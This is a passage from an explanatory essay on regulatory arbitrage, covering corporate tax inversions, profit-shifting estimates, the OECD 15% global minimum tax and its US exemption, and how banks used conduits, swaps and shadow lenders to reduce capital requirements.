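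The Treasury acted because ten companies with about $300bn in assets had proposed inversions that year, more than the combined assets of all 48 companies that had inverted in the previous two decades. Only four of the ten completed their inversions. Some of the remaining six cancelled for other reasons. Pfizer, the largest, had failed to agree terms with Britain's AstraZeneca. Foreign companies later bought three of the six, which put them under foreign parents anyway. The Congressional Budget Office considers a takeover more likely than an inversion to move real work abroad.

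### How a change in counting ended the Pfizer-Allergan merger

Pfizer tried again in November 2015 through a $160bn merger with Allergan, an Irish drug company. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the merged company, below the 60% threshold, so section 7874 would not have applied at all.

Allergan was large enough for this only because it had absorbed several American companies. Formerly called Actavis, it had become Irish by buying Warner Chilcott, and had since bought two American drug companies, Forest Laboratories and the original Allergan, partly with its own shares. Each purchase made it a bigger foreign partner for the next American company that wanted to leave the United States.

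On 4 April 2016 the Treasury issued a rule against such "serial" inversions. When calculating ownership, it would disregard any shares in the foreign company whose value came from American companies that the foreign company had bought with stock in the previous three years. Marples and Gravelle cite an estimate by Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, that this raised the Pfizer shareholders' calculated stake from 56% to about 70%. That implies the rule removed about 20 of the 44 percentage points belonging to Allergan's shareholders, which left Pfizer's with 56 out of 80.

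At 70%, the new parent would still have counted as foreign. But the group would have faced the penalties, including the tax on hopscotch loans, and Pfizer had $73bn of untaxed foreign earnings by 2012. The companies abandoned the merger two days after the Treasury announced the rule (Fortune, *Pfizer and Allergan Scrap $160 Billion Deal*, 2016) and blamed the rule for their decision (*Anti-Inversion Rules, the Pfizer-Allergan Merger, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Challenge*, 2017). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the rule in court, but the Treasury issued a final version with minor changes in 2018.

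This time the government did the redrafting. After the parties announced the largest inversion ever proposed, an agency stopped it by changing how it counted shares. The thresholds in the statute stayed the same.

### Inversions after 2016

Companies still proposed at least 14 new inversions between September 2014 and January 2017, and had completed 11 of them by the end of 2016. Other American companies merged with foreign companies of about their own size, which kept their shareholders' stake in the merged company well below 60%. For example, Praxair, an American industrial gas company, and Germany's Linde agreed to a merger that would give each company's shareholders about half of the new company. Few companies would make such a large commercial commitment for tax reasons alone.

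In December 2017, Congress cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. It also began taxing most foreign profits each year at a reduced rate, rather than only when companies brought them home. Companies had to pay a one-time tax of 8% or 15.5% on the profits they had already built up abroad. A company that inverted within ten years would have to pay 35% on those profits instead.

The Treasury's rules probably did most to stop inversions, and the tax cut then reduced the incentive to look for a way around them. Marples and Gravelle report that purchases of American businesses by investors from Ireland, a favourite destination, fell from $176bn in 2015 to $35bn in 2016 and $7bn in 2017. The Treasury's rules explain the 2016 fall better than the tax cut does. Some of the 2017 fall may reflect companies waiting for the tax cut, since Pfizer's chief executive said that year that large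 deals were on hold. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lower corporate taxes, credits the tax cut with ending inversions. Its *Recalling Inversions* (2021) found no report of a major one since the law passed, but the decline had begun before then.

Inversions had largely stopped by 2018, but most of these companies kept their intellectual property abroad. Treasury & Risk's *Tax Law Fails to Kill Off Corporate America's Prize* (2018) described inverting as generally the last step, which gave companies easier access to cash after years of moving patents and other rights to low-tax countries.

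### Three channels for shifting profits

A corporate group can shift profits because its subsidiaries trade with one another at prices the group sets. Gidron, Wier and Zucman describe three channels for this in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*.

The first channel is the transfer price, which is the price one subsidiary charges another for goods or services. If a subsidiary in a high-tax country sells a component worth $100 to a sister company in a low-tax country for $70, $30 of profit moves to the low-tax country. The second channel is loans within the group, which work in the same way as earnings stripping after an inversion. The third is the location of intellectual property, where a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns a patent, trademark or algorithm and the rest of the group pays to use it.

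For example, a drug company makes and sells a medicine in its home country, where it earns $1bn a year in revenue, has costs of $600m and pays tax at 30%. It transfers the patent to an Irish subsidiary, which pays 12.5%. The home company now pays the subsidiary a royalty of 30% of sales, or $300m, and deducts it as a business expense.

| | Patent at home | Patent in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Profit reported at home | $400m | $100m |
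| Profit reported in Ireland | $0 | $300m |
| Home tax at 30% | $120m | $30m |
| Irish tax at 12.5% | $0 | $37.5m |
| Total tax | $120m | $67.5m |

The group saves $52.5m a year. The saving is the royalty multiplied by the difference between the two tax rates:

*tax saved = royalty × (home rate − low rate) = $300m × (30% − 12.5%) = $52.5m*

The home government loses $90m, of which Ireland collects $37.5m and the company's owners keep the rest. All the profit that leaves the home accounts appears in the Irish ones, so leakage is 100%. The factory, laboratory, staff and patients do not move. In 2016 Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $19.2bn in revenue in Bermuda, where it employed hardly anyone.

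Tax authorities try to prevent this with the arm's-length principle, which requires subsidiaries to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. This works reasonably well for goods with market prices, such as steel or wheat, but badly for a patent that its owner has never licensed to an outsider. If the tax office successfully argued that the royalty should be $200m, the saving would fall to $35m, but the structure would still be worth keeping. The group should also pay a market price when it first transfers the patent, which gives it a reason to do so early, before anyone knows how well the medicine will sell. Gidron and colleagues cite research finding that stricter enforcement seems mainly to have created more work for tax professionals.

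Once a group has set up such a structure, shifting another dollar costs very little. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2021), in *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide*, argue that companies therefore look for the lowest rate available rather than settle for one that is merely lower. They find that multinationals report roughly $30,000 to $50,000 of profit per employee in countries where the effective tax rate (tax divided by profit) is above 10%, and that this figure climbs steeply as the rate falls below 10%. They estimate that 85% of shifted profit goes to countries with effective rates under 10%. Effective rates can be far below official ones. Luxembourg's official rate was 29% in 2017, but they estimate that multinationals there paid about 1%.

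### How much profit moves

Companies don't report how much profit they have shifted, so researchers must estimate it. Gidron and colleagues do this by comparing profits with wages. In Ireland in 2015, locally owned firms made about 50 cents of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, while foreign-owned firms made about $8. They assume that the foreign firms would also have made 50 cents without profit shifting, and count the other $7.50 as shifted. They repeat this for each tax haven, which they define as a country where foreign firms are unusually profitable and the effective tax rate is below 15%.

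Foreign firms are more profitable than local ones in havens but slightly less profitable elsewhere, which suggests that tax explains the gap in havens. Earlier work with the same method found that differences in industry, equipment and research spending, such as those between a foreign drug company and a local builder, do not explain it. The method's estimate of $616bn of excess profit in havens in 2015 is also close to the $649bn of unusually high royalties, interest and fees that havens received from other countries that year.

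On this measure, multinationals shifted 4% of their foreign profits (those booked outside the country of their headquarters) to havens in 1975 and 34%, or $1,038bn, in 2023. Governments lost $267bn in tax to this shifting in 2023, equal to about 8% of the corporate tax they collected. The shifted share rose from about 22% in 2010 to 36% in 2015, peaked at 37% in 2016 and has fallen unevenly since. The figures before 2015 are less certain because they rest on the assumption that American companies always accounted for about half of all profit shifting.

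American companies account for the whole decline since 2018. They shifted 51% of their foreign profits that year and 41% in 2023, while the share for other companies rose from 27% to 31%. The American tax cut could explain the decline, since shifting a dollar of profit from the United States to a country with no tax saved 35 cents before the cut and at most 21 cents after it. Gidron and colleagues do not claim that it does, and other governments were also tightening their rules. But the amount of profit leaving the United States rose from $132bn in 2017 to $176bn in 2023, even as the tax lost fell from 17% of American corporate tax revenue to 7%. At a lower rate, the government loses less tax on each dollar shifted.

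### Why the estimates differ

Garcia-Bernardo and Janský reach a similar total by a different method. They use country-by-country reports, in which large multinationals must tell tax authorities their profits, taxes and staff in every country, to estimate how far reported profits respond to tax rates. They find that companies shifted over $850bn in profits in 2017 and that governments lost $200bn to $300bn in revenue. Gidron and colleagues put the figures for that year at $732bn and $205bn. The two studies agree more closely on the total than on which countries gain and lose profits. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský's own models give different results for which havens are largest, and even for whether Britain gains or loses profits overall. They also find that poorer countries tend to lose a larger share of their total tax revenue than rich ones.

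The most damaging criticism of such estimates is that they count some profits twice. Suppose an American group owns a Luxembourg holding company, which owns a German factory that earns $100m. In the main American survey of multinationals, the factory reports $100m in Germany, and the holding company reports the same $100m in Luxembourg. A researcher who adds up the profits in Luxembourg will include $100m that nobody shifted there. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, show that this kind of income grew from 27% of foreign subsidiaries' net income in the survey in 1990 to 67% in 2016. When they corrected a well-known estimate by the economist Kimberly Clausing for double counting, the estimated American tax loss for 2012 fell from between $77bn and $111bn to $10bn.

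That correction rules out some of the most alarming older figures but is less of a problem for the two global estimates. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský adjust their data for double counting, and Gidron and colleagues say their main sources, national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned firms, do not count profits twice. Blouin and Robinson doubt that country-by-country reports can be fully corrected, because companies have not all treated income from indirectly owned subsidiaries in the same way.

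Studies of individual companies' reports tend to give smaller totals. In *Global Profit Shifting of Multinational Companies*, Fuest, Greil and colleagues used reports from more than 3,600 multinationals to estimate a worldwide tax loss of €162bn a year, or 12% of the tax large multinationals pay. Estimates for Germany differ more. *Corporate Profit Shifting and the Role of Tax Havens* finds that German multinationals report only 9% of their global profits in havens. Tax explains about 40% of that share, which costs Germany €5.4bn of taxable profit a year. Gidron and colleagues estimate that $104bn of profit left Germany in 2022. Much of the gap arises because their figure includes foreign companies operating in Germany.

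Older research on how companies respond to tax rates also suggested less profit shifting. Blouin and Robinson cite a consensus estimate that cutting a country's tax rate by ten percentage points raises the profits reported there by about 8%, which is hard to reconcile with a third of all foreign profits being shifted. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský's explanation is that a cut from 30% to 20% attracts little profit, while a cut from 10% to almost nothing attracts a great deal, so an average across all countries understates the response in tax havens.

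The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, accepted much of the arithmetic in an early version of the Zucman estimates but disputed the interpretation. It argued that most of the profit moved between European countries, many of which offer low rates on patent income, and that this was ordinary tax competition. It was right about the geography, since the newer figures show that Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands received nearly half of all shifted profits in 2023. But the country that loses the revenue is no better off when the profit goes to Dublin rather than Bermuda.

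The evidence supports a loss in the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year, with a wide margin of error. There is more agreement about who does the shifting. In *The Distribution of Profit Shifting*, Clifford, Miethe and Semelet (2025) used German central bank records of each group's foreign subsidiaries, including those in havens. They found that a group's tax payments fall quickly after it adds its first haven subsidiary. Fewer than half of the groups below the median size have one, but almost all of the largest do. German groups shifted €19bn to havens in 2022. Groups with annual revenue above €750m, the threshold for the new 15% global minimum tax, accounted for 95% of it. Most of that concentration comes from the size of their profits, though large groups also shift somewhat more per employee.

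## Agreeing on a minimum: the 15% global corporate tax

In October 2021 more than 135 governments agreed, in talks run by the OECD, that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. Officials call the scheme Pillar Two because it was the second half of a wider tax deal. Countries can keep lower rates, but if one taxes a large group's profits at less than 15%, other countries can collect the difference, which leaves the group little reason to move profits there.

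### How the top-up tax works

The rules cover groups with annual revenue of at least €750m. Each group adds up the profits and taxes of all its subsidiaries in a country to find its effective tax rate there. It starts from the profits in its financial accounts rather than those on its tax return, so a country with a high official rate and generous deductions can still fall below 15%. If it does, the group owes a top-up tax for that country:

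*top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − carve-out)*

The carve-out exempts an ordinary return on real business activity from the minimum tax. The exempt amount is a percentage of the group's payroll in the country plus a percentage of the value of its tangible assets there, such as buildings and machinery. Both percentages are falling in stages and will reach 5% in 2033.

Suppose a group makes a profit of 100 in a low-tax country and pays 5 in tax. Its effective rate is 5%, which is 10 percentage points below the 15% minimum. If its carve-out is 20, the top-up tax is 10% of 80, or 8, and its total tax rises from 5 to 13. A group that books the same profit but has no staff or assets in the country has no carve-out and would pay the full 15.

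The low-tax country has the first right to collect the 8, through a local top-up tax (officially a "qualified domestic minimum top-up tax"). If it has no such tax, the home country of the group's ultimate parent collects the 8 under the parent-country rule (officially the "income inclusion rule"). If that country has not adopted the rule, the home country of a holding company lower down in the group may apply it instead. If none of these countries collects the 8, other countries where the group operates can do so under the "undertaxed profits rule". They divide it according to each country's share of the group's staff and tangible assets.

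If the low-tax country refuses to collect the 8, another government will, so the group saves nothing and the country loses the revenue. The country could raise its ordinary rate to 15%, which would bring in 10 rather than 8, but smaller firms would then pay the higher rate too, and the country would lose some of its appeal to groups choosing where to build a factory. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, find that most of the larger low-tax countries preferred a local top-up tax. Ireland kept its ordinary rate at 12.5%, Bulgaria and Qatar at 10% and Hungary at 9%, and all four added a local top-up tax.

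A floor can therefore work even when some countries stay out. A group can escape it only if neither the low-tax country nor the parent's home country has adopted the rules, and the group does little business in countries that apply the backstop. Moving the parent company, as in an inversion, would not help much. If a German group moved its parent to a country outside the scheme, the right to collect the 8 would pass from Germany to the countries with the backstop.

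The floor reduces the gain from shifting profits but does not remove it. The drug company in the previous section saved $52.5m a year by paying a $300m royalty to its Irish subsidiary. With the Irish rate topped up from 12.5% to 15%, against 30% at home, it saves $45m. Had it used a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, its saving would have halved, from $90m to $45m. This larger reduction matters because most shifted profit goes to countries with very low effective rates. But the company's home government loses as much as before, and the country that receives the profit can keep the top-up.

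### How the United States obtained an exception

The United States joined the 2021 agreement, but Congress never adopted the rules. The country already had its own minimum tax, a reduced-rate tax on foreign profits introduced in 2017. That tax is calculated on a group's combined foreign profits, while Pillar Two is calculated separately for each country. Suppose an American group earns $100m in the Cayman Islands, which do not tax it, and $100m in Germany, which taxes it at 30%. Its average foreign rate is 15%, so it may owe no American minimum tax. Under Pillar Two, it would owe $15m on the Cayman profit if it had no staff or assets there.

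The backstop gave other governments a way to collect that $15m without American consent. In response, Congress considered section 899 in 2025. *G7 statement on application of Pillar Two to US* (Simmons & Simmons, 2025) reports that it would have imposed extra taxes on residents of countries whose taxes the United States judged to discriminate against American companies. On 28 June 2025 the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, agreed to exclude groups with an American parent from both the parent-country rule and the backstop, for both domestic and foreign profits. The G7 (2025) described the removal of section 899 as "crucial" to the understanding. Congress passed its tax bill without the provision a few days later.

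The OECD-led negotiating group accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026 as part of a "side-by-side" package. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* puts the group's membership at 147 countries and territories. Other countries may apply for the same treatment, but so far only the United States has qualified. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, an applicant needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a 15% minimum tax based on accounting profits and a broad tax on its companies' foreign profits. There must also be no material risk that its multinationals will pay less than 15% overall, at home or abroad.

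The exemption covers financial years from 2026, so American groups still have to apply the full rules for 2024 and 2025. They also remain subject to local top-up taxes. The table shows who can now collect the 8 in the earlier example.

| | German parent | American parent | Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-tax country has a local top-up tax | Low-tax country | Low-tax country | Low-tax country |
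| Low-tax country has none | Germany | Nobody, though American minimum tax may apply | A holding company's home country, or countries with the backstop |

The package also gives low-tax countries a reason not to exempt American groups from their local top-up taxes. KPMG (2026) warns that such an exemption would put the tax's qualified status at risk. Without that status, other governments would no longer have to subtract the local tax from the top-up they charge the country's other multinationals. The United States must let its companies credit local top-up taxes against American tax on the same terms as other foreign taxes.

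### Adoption and early results

Koch and colleagues count 62 countries and territories with a local top-up tax by 2026, 47 with the parent-country rule and 33 with the backstop, out of 218 with data. More than 70% have none of the three. The European Union requires its members to adopt the parent-country rule and the backstop, although a few small members have postponed doing so. Of the 33 places with the backstop, 26 are in Europe. China and India have not adopted any of the rules.

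The low-tax countries matter most, and their record is better. Of the 22 places that Koch and colleagues class as tax havens, 14 have a local top-up tax, but the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands do not. Koch and colleagues also count Bermuda as lacking one, but since 2025 it has charged multinationals above the €750m threshold a 15% corporate tax, which has much the same effect.

The best evidence on results so far comes from *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper by Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza (2026). It compares corporate groups just above the revenue threshold with groups just below it, before and after the rules took effect in 2024. If both would otherwise have changed in the same way, any new difference between them is the effect of the tax. Effective tax rates rose by 1.7 percentage points, and the study found no clear fall in investment or employment.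 From this the OECD estimated that governments raised an extra €79bn to €109bn in 2024, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*.

That estimate is less certain than the comparison behind it, because it applies a result for companies near the threshold to much larger ones, which do most of the profit shifting and may respond differently. It is also well below the $155bn to $192bn a year that the OECD projected in *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024), though that projection was for a fully working system. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026), Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the investment finding is premature too. Michel applies other research on taxes and investment to the 1.7-point rise and expects investment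 to fall by about 8% eventually. One year is too short to rule that out, since companies plan large projects years ahead.

The tax's effect on profit shifting has not yet been measured in a comparable way. OECD (2026) modelling predicts that the tax will reduce profit shifting by 23% to 45%, compared with no minimum tax, and narrow the differences in effective rates between countries by 19% to 25%. EY (2026) reports that the same model puts the extra revenue at $91bn to $155bn a year, after allowing for the American exemption. The fall from the 2024 projection does not measure the revenue lost to the exemption, because the OECD also updated its data and its assumptions about which countries would take part.

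Some of the clearest winners are low-tax countries. Ireland expects its top-up tax to bring in €5bn next year and about €3bn a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, quotes Financial Times reporting that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Guernsey's treasury lead told the newspaper that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. This low departure rate fits the order of collection, since most of them would owe the same top-up elsewhere. The revenue is not evidence that profits are returning to the countries where companies earned them. Revenue may fall if the policy succeeds, because a haven can tax only the profits that companies still report there.

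Governments have also stopped cutting their official tax rates, at least for now. Koch and colleagues find that the average rate in OECD countries fell from 24.7% in 2015 to 23.3% in 2021, then rose to 24.2% by 2025. In tax havens it rose from 13.3% to 14.6% between 2021 and 2025. The pandemic left many governments short of money in the same years, so the minimum tax may not be the only cause.

### Competition through tax credits

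A government can still attract companies by giving some of the tax back, if it does so in the right form. Suppose a group earns 100, owes 15 in tax and receives a credit of 5 for its research spending. If the credit counts as a tax cut, the group has paid only 10, so it owes a top-up of 5 and gains nothing from the credit.

Pillar Two treats refundable credits more favorably. The government pays these credits in cash when the group owes too little tax to use them, and they count as income. With a refundable credit of 5, the group has paid 15 on an income of 105, an effective rate of 14.3%. Ignoring any carve-out, the top-up is only 0.75, so the group keeps 4.25 of the credit. It meets the 15% minimum under the rules while paying governments a net 10.75.

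The January 2026 package goes further by letting groups count certain tax credits for spending or production as tax paid, so these credits trigger no top-up. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* gives the main limit on credits counted this way as 5.5% of payroll or of the depreciation on tangible assets in the country, whichever is higher.

Koch and colleagues list Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore among the countries that have introduced or redesigned credits to fit the rules. Bermuda followed its new 15% tax with credits, aimed mainly at insurers, for companies that employ people and spend money on the island. Poorer countries are less able to compete this way. Many relied on tax holidays, which cost no cash up front but now trigger top-up taxes, and they can't easily afford to offer refundable credits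 instead.

This competition differs from the kind Pillar Two set out to stop, because a company has to hire people, do research or build something to earn the credits. That costs far more than transferring a patent to a subsidiary with no staff. The credits therefore do less to encourage companies to shift profits on paper, but they may draw more real work away from other countries, at the expense of taxpayers in the countries offering the credits.

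### Whether the floor can hold without the United States

In the optimistic case, local top-up taxes will now be the main way of enforcing the minimum, because American groups have to pay them and governments that receive the money have a reason to keep them. But low-tax countries originally adopted these taxes because another country would otherwise collect the money, and that is no longer true for American groups.

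If a low-tax country collects 8 in local top-up tax from each of two identical groups, one German and one American, it would lose 16 by repealing the tax. The German group would still pay 8, now to Germany. The country would be giving up 16 to save the American group at most 8, which is a poor bargain. In a country where nearly all the large multinationals are American, repeal costs the government about what it saves the companies, as with an ordinary tax cut, and it may be worth doing to attract more of them. Local top-up taxes are therefore least secure in the countries that depend most on American investment. Ireland is one of them, but its expected receipts give it a strong reason to keep the tax.

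Koch and colleagues offer some statistical support for this concern. Across 104 countries, a country was more likely to have a local top-up tax if the parent-country rule was more widely adopted among its ten largest sources of foreign investment. When adoption among those investor countries was 10 percentage points higher, the likelihood of a local top-up tax was 7.7 points higher. The comparison controls for tax rates, the size of the economy and other factors, but it cannot prove that one government's choice caused another's.

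Michel thinks the exemption costs little, because the OECD found that the minimum tax affected American groups less than others in 2024. But no country applied the backstop that year, according to Koch and colleagues' records, so the 2024 figures cannot show how much it would have raised from American groups. Michel also argues that coordination was unnecessary, since the largest tax increases were among groups subject to the parent-country rule, which any government could have adopted alone. But a rule that applies only to the parent company gives a group a reason to move its parent, as the history of inversions shows, and the backstop was meant to address that problem.

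The exemption now makes the United States the one place where a group could avoid some top-up tax by moving its parent. Mayer Brown raises the possibility that foreign groups will invert into the United States, but does not point to any that have. They would have to move the ultimate parent, because an American holding company in the middle of the group does not qualify. A German group with $100m of untaxed profit in the Cayman Islands, and no staff or assets there, could save up to $15m a year. But it would save only on profits in places without a local top-up tax, and it would have to accept American tax on its worldwide business. Few groups are likely to find that worthwhile for tax reasons alone.

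Groups that already have an American parent get the advantage without moving. Koch and colleagues cite earlier research that found large European multinationals pay higher effective rates on average than comparable American and Chinese ones. That gap existed before the exemption, which may now widen it.

A floor can therefore survive without the largest economy as long as other governments can tax its companies' profits where the companies report them. The United States stopped those governments from also taxing profits that its companies report elsewhere. They could legally have used the backstop, but they gave it up for American groups when their own companies faced retaliation in the American market. A small country outside the scheme could not have made that threat. Brazil has already asked about an exemption, and if China and India obtained one too, low-tax countries would have even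 less reason to keep their local top-up taxes. The negotiating group has promised to review the arrangement's effects by 2029.

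## Restructuring and relabelling: banks, shadow banks and crypto firms

Financial firms can often come under a lighter rule just by redrafting a contract, whereas a multinational that shifts its profits needs at least a subsidiary in another country. Redrafting can be enough because many financial rules depend on the legal form of a promise, the company that makes it or the regulator that licenses that company. For banks, the most important of these rules are capital requirements, which make a bank fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the first losses when loans go bad.

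### How a conduit saved capital

Before 2008, a bank had to hold about $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary business loans on its books. It could avoid most of this by setting up a conduit, a separate company that existed only to buy and hold loans and other assets. The conduit raised money by selling commercial paper (short-term debt) to cautious investors such as money market funds. Its assets typically matured in three to five years and its paper in 30 days or less, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old.

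Investors bought the paper because the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) shows that the wording of this promise determined how much capital the bank needed. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the assets. Regulators treated that like keeping the loans and required the full $8. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay investors only if the assets were not in default. Regulators saw this as protection against a temporary shortage of cash rather than against bad loans, and at first required no capital for it.

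Banks then drafted liquidity guarantees that also covered bad loans. They defined default as, for example, a fall in the assets' credit rating below investment grade, or a rise in late payments above a set level. Rating agencies usually warned of such downgrades well in advance, and late payments rise slowly. Since the paper fell due within weeks, investors could almost always collect from the bank before the assets counted as being in default. The bank was therefore making nearly the same promise as in a credit guarantee, but had to hold less capital against it.

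| How the bank held $100 of loans | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| On its own books | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, United States until 2004 | $0 |
| The same, United States from 2004 | $0.80 |
| The same, European banks using the standard approach of the Basel II rules | $1.60 |

Acharya and colleagues assume that capital costs a bank about five percentage points a year more than short-term borrowing, so the full requirement of $8 per $100 of assets would cost an extra 40 cents a year. The few banks that published their income from conduits earned only about 10 cents a year on each $100, so with the full requirement they would have lost about 30 cents. With no requirement a bank kept the whole 10 cents, and with the American requirement of 2004 it still kept about 6. These rough figures suggest that conduits made money only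 because of the capital rule.

### Who bore the losses

Conduits' outstanding paper grew from $650bn in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion by July 2007. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and alarmed investors stopped renewing conduit paper. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight borrowing and the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December outstanding conduit paper had fallen to $833bn, and the banks had to honour their guarantees.

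To find out who lost money, Acharya and colleagues checked which conduits had failed to repay investors by the end of 2008. Only 2.5% of the conduits' commercial paper defaulted, and none of that had a credit or liquidity guarantee. Nobody published the losses on the conduits' assets, so the researchers assumed a loss of between 5% and 15%. On that assumption, the sponsors, mostly commercial banks, lost $68bn to $204bn, and outside investors lost $1.7bn to $5.2bn.

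Banks can normally hold less capital after selling loans to investors because the investors take over the risk, but here the banks were allowed to hold less capital even though they kept the risk. The Dutch bank ABN Amro, for example, had $31bn of regulatory capital and sponsored conduits with $69bn of commercial paper. A 5% loss on the conduits' assets would have cost the bank $3.4bn, or 11% of that capital.

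Acharya and colleagues found evidence that banks sponsored conduits to save capital, rather than for some other reason such as a good investment opportunity. Among 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006, those with less equity for their size sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees. They did not sponsor more with credit guarantees, which exposed them to almost the same risks but saved no capital. A bank that only wanted the assets would have had no reason to prefer one guarantee to the other. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in conduits as for assets on a bank's books, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

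### AIG's trades in London

The American insurance group AIG nearly failed in 2008 because of trades by a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which had an office in London. The subsidiary sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a debt goes bad. A swap works much like an insurance policy, but American law did not class it as one, so AIG did not have to keep the reserves required of an insurer. Riles stresses in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* that the trading was largely beyond the reach of American insurance and finance regulators, even though AIG was incorporated in Delaware and run from New York. The American government put $182bn of taxpayers' money at risk to rescue AIG, though it later recovered what it had paid out.

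On paper, AIG had a regulator for the whole group. A European directive required foreign financial companies operating in Europe to have a "consolidated supervisor" at home, one that oversees all of a group's companies together. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American agency that regulated savings banks, took on this role for AIG, and the French banking regulator accepted it as sufficient. The agency's director later compared its oversight of the subsidiary to "a gnat on an elephant". The French regulator later denied having had any authority over the subsidiary.

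Capital rules also brought AIG many of its customers. AIG disclosed in its annual report for 2007 that $379bn of the $527bn in its main class of swaps gave financial institutions, mostly European, relief from capital requirements. A bank that bought such a swap could hold less capital against its loans, because AIG had promised to cover the losses. The risk moved from banks that had to hold capital against it to a company that did not. AIG's worst losses came from other swaps, on mortgage-backed securities, so the capital-relief swaps did not cause its collapse.

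### Whether banks seek lighter rules abroad

Conduits and AIG are famous because they went wrong. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied banks in general. They measured how quickly banks from 26 mostly rich countries expanded their lending and investment in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007, and compared this growth with surveys of bank regulation in the home and recipient countries. Money flowed faster from countries with strict capital rules and many limits on banks' activities, and towards countries with looser capital rules and fewer limits. Banks based in strict countries were also more likely to open a branch or subsidiary in a lenient one.

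Causation could run the other way, because governments may change their rules in response to money flowing in or out. Houston and colleagues controlled for permanent differences between countries, used statistical techniques meant to isolate the effect of regulation, and checked whether changes in rules were associated with changes in flows. Their result held, although they concede that reverse causation is hard to rule out.

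They also found that differences in regulation mattered much more when the receiving country had an advanced economy and strong protection for property and creditors. Light rules alone attracted little money, because lenders also need courts that will make borrowers repay. Technology firms stay in California for a similar reason, since its rules come together with other things the firms need.

The study probably misses much of the cheapest arbitrage, such as American banks booking American business through London. Its data classify banks by nationality, so a loan from an American bank's London office to another American bank in New York counts as domestic and is left out of the figures, which cover only lending to foreigners.

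The evidence on bank takeovers is more reassuring. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Taboada summarises a study, conducted with the economist Andrew Karolyi, of 7,297 domestic and 916 cross-border bank takeovers from 1995 to 2012. Buyers in the cross-border deals were more likely to come from countries with strict rules, as the arbitrage explanation predicts, but they did not necessarily pick targets in the countries with the weakest regulation. When a deal became public, the target's share price and the combined value of the two banks both rose more if the buyer came from a country with strict rules.

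Karolyi and Taboada read this as evidence that buyers escape some needlessly costly rules and bring better supervision to the banks they buy. Buyers' choice of countries supports that reading better than the share prices do, because share prices would also rise if a takeover let the two banks take more risk at the expense of a foreign government's rescue fund.

### Lending that moves outside the banks' rules

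When a government tightens the rules for banks, borrowers can turn to lenders that the rules do not cover. British data allow an unusually direct estimate of this leakage. From 1998 to 2007, the British regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank and changed it from time to time. These requirements covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' British branches, because a branch is legally part of the foreign bank and follows its home country's capital rules.

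Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that banks facing higher requirements cut their lending, while foreign branches increased theirs by about a third of that amount. The other two-thirds of the reduction remained, even though the branches were already in the same city and competing for the same customers. The estimate excludes borrowing that moved to bond markets or non-bank lenders, so total leakage may have been higher.

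Shadow banks are lenders that do the work of banks without being regulated as banks. Conduits were one kind. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments agreed on stricter rules for banks. According to Riles, financiers responded by booking their deals through shadow banks, which those rules did not cover.

That shift could have had other causes, such as better technology. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to separate the effects of regulation and technology in the market for American home loans, where shadow banks' share of new lending nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Shadow banks gained the most ground where local banks were under the most pressure from capital rules and other regulation. They estimate, using a model of the market, that regulation accounts for about 60% of the growth and technology for about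 30%. The split depends on the model, but the local pattern would be hard to explain by technology alone, since online lenders could reach borrowers anywhere.

The same incentive now applies to private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. Suppose a company wants to borrow $100. If a bank makes the loan, it needs about $8 of capital. A fund could instead make the loan with $50 from its investors and $50 borrowed from the bank. If the bank has first claim on the fund's assets, American capital rules may count only 20% of its $50 loan, or $10. The bank then needs 8% of $10, or 80 cents, which is a fifth as much capital per dollar lent as if it had lent to the company directly.

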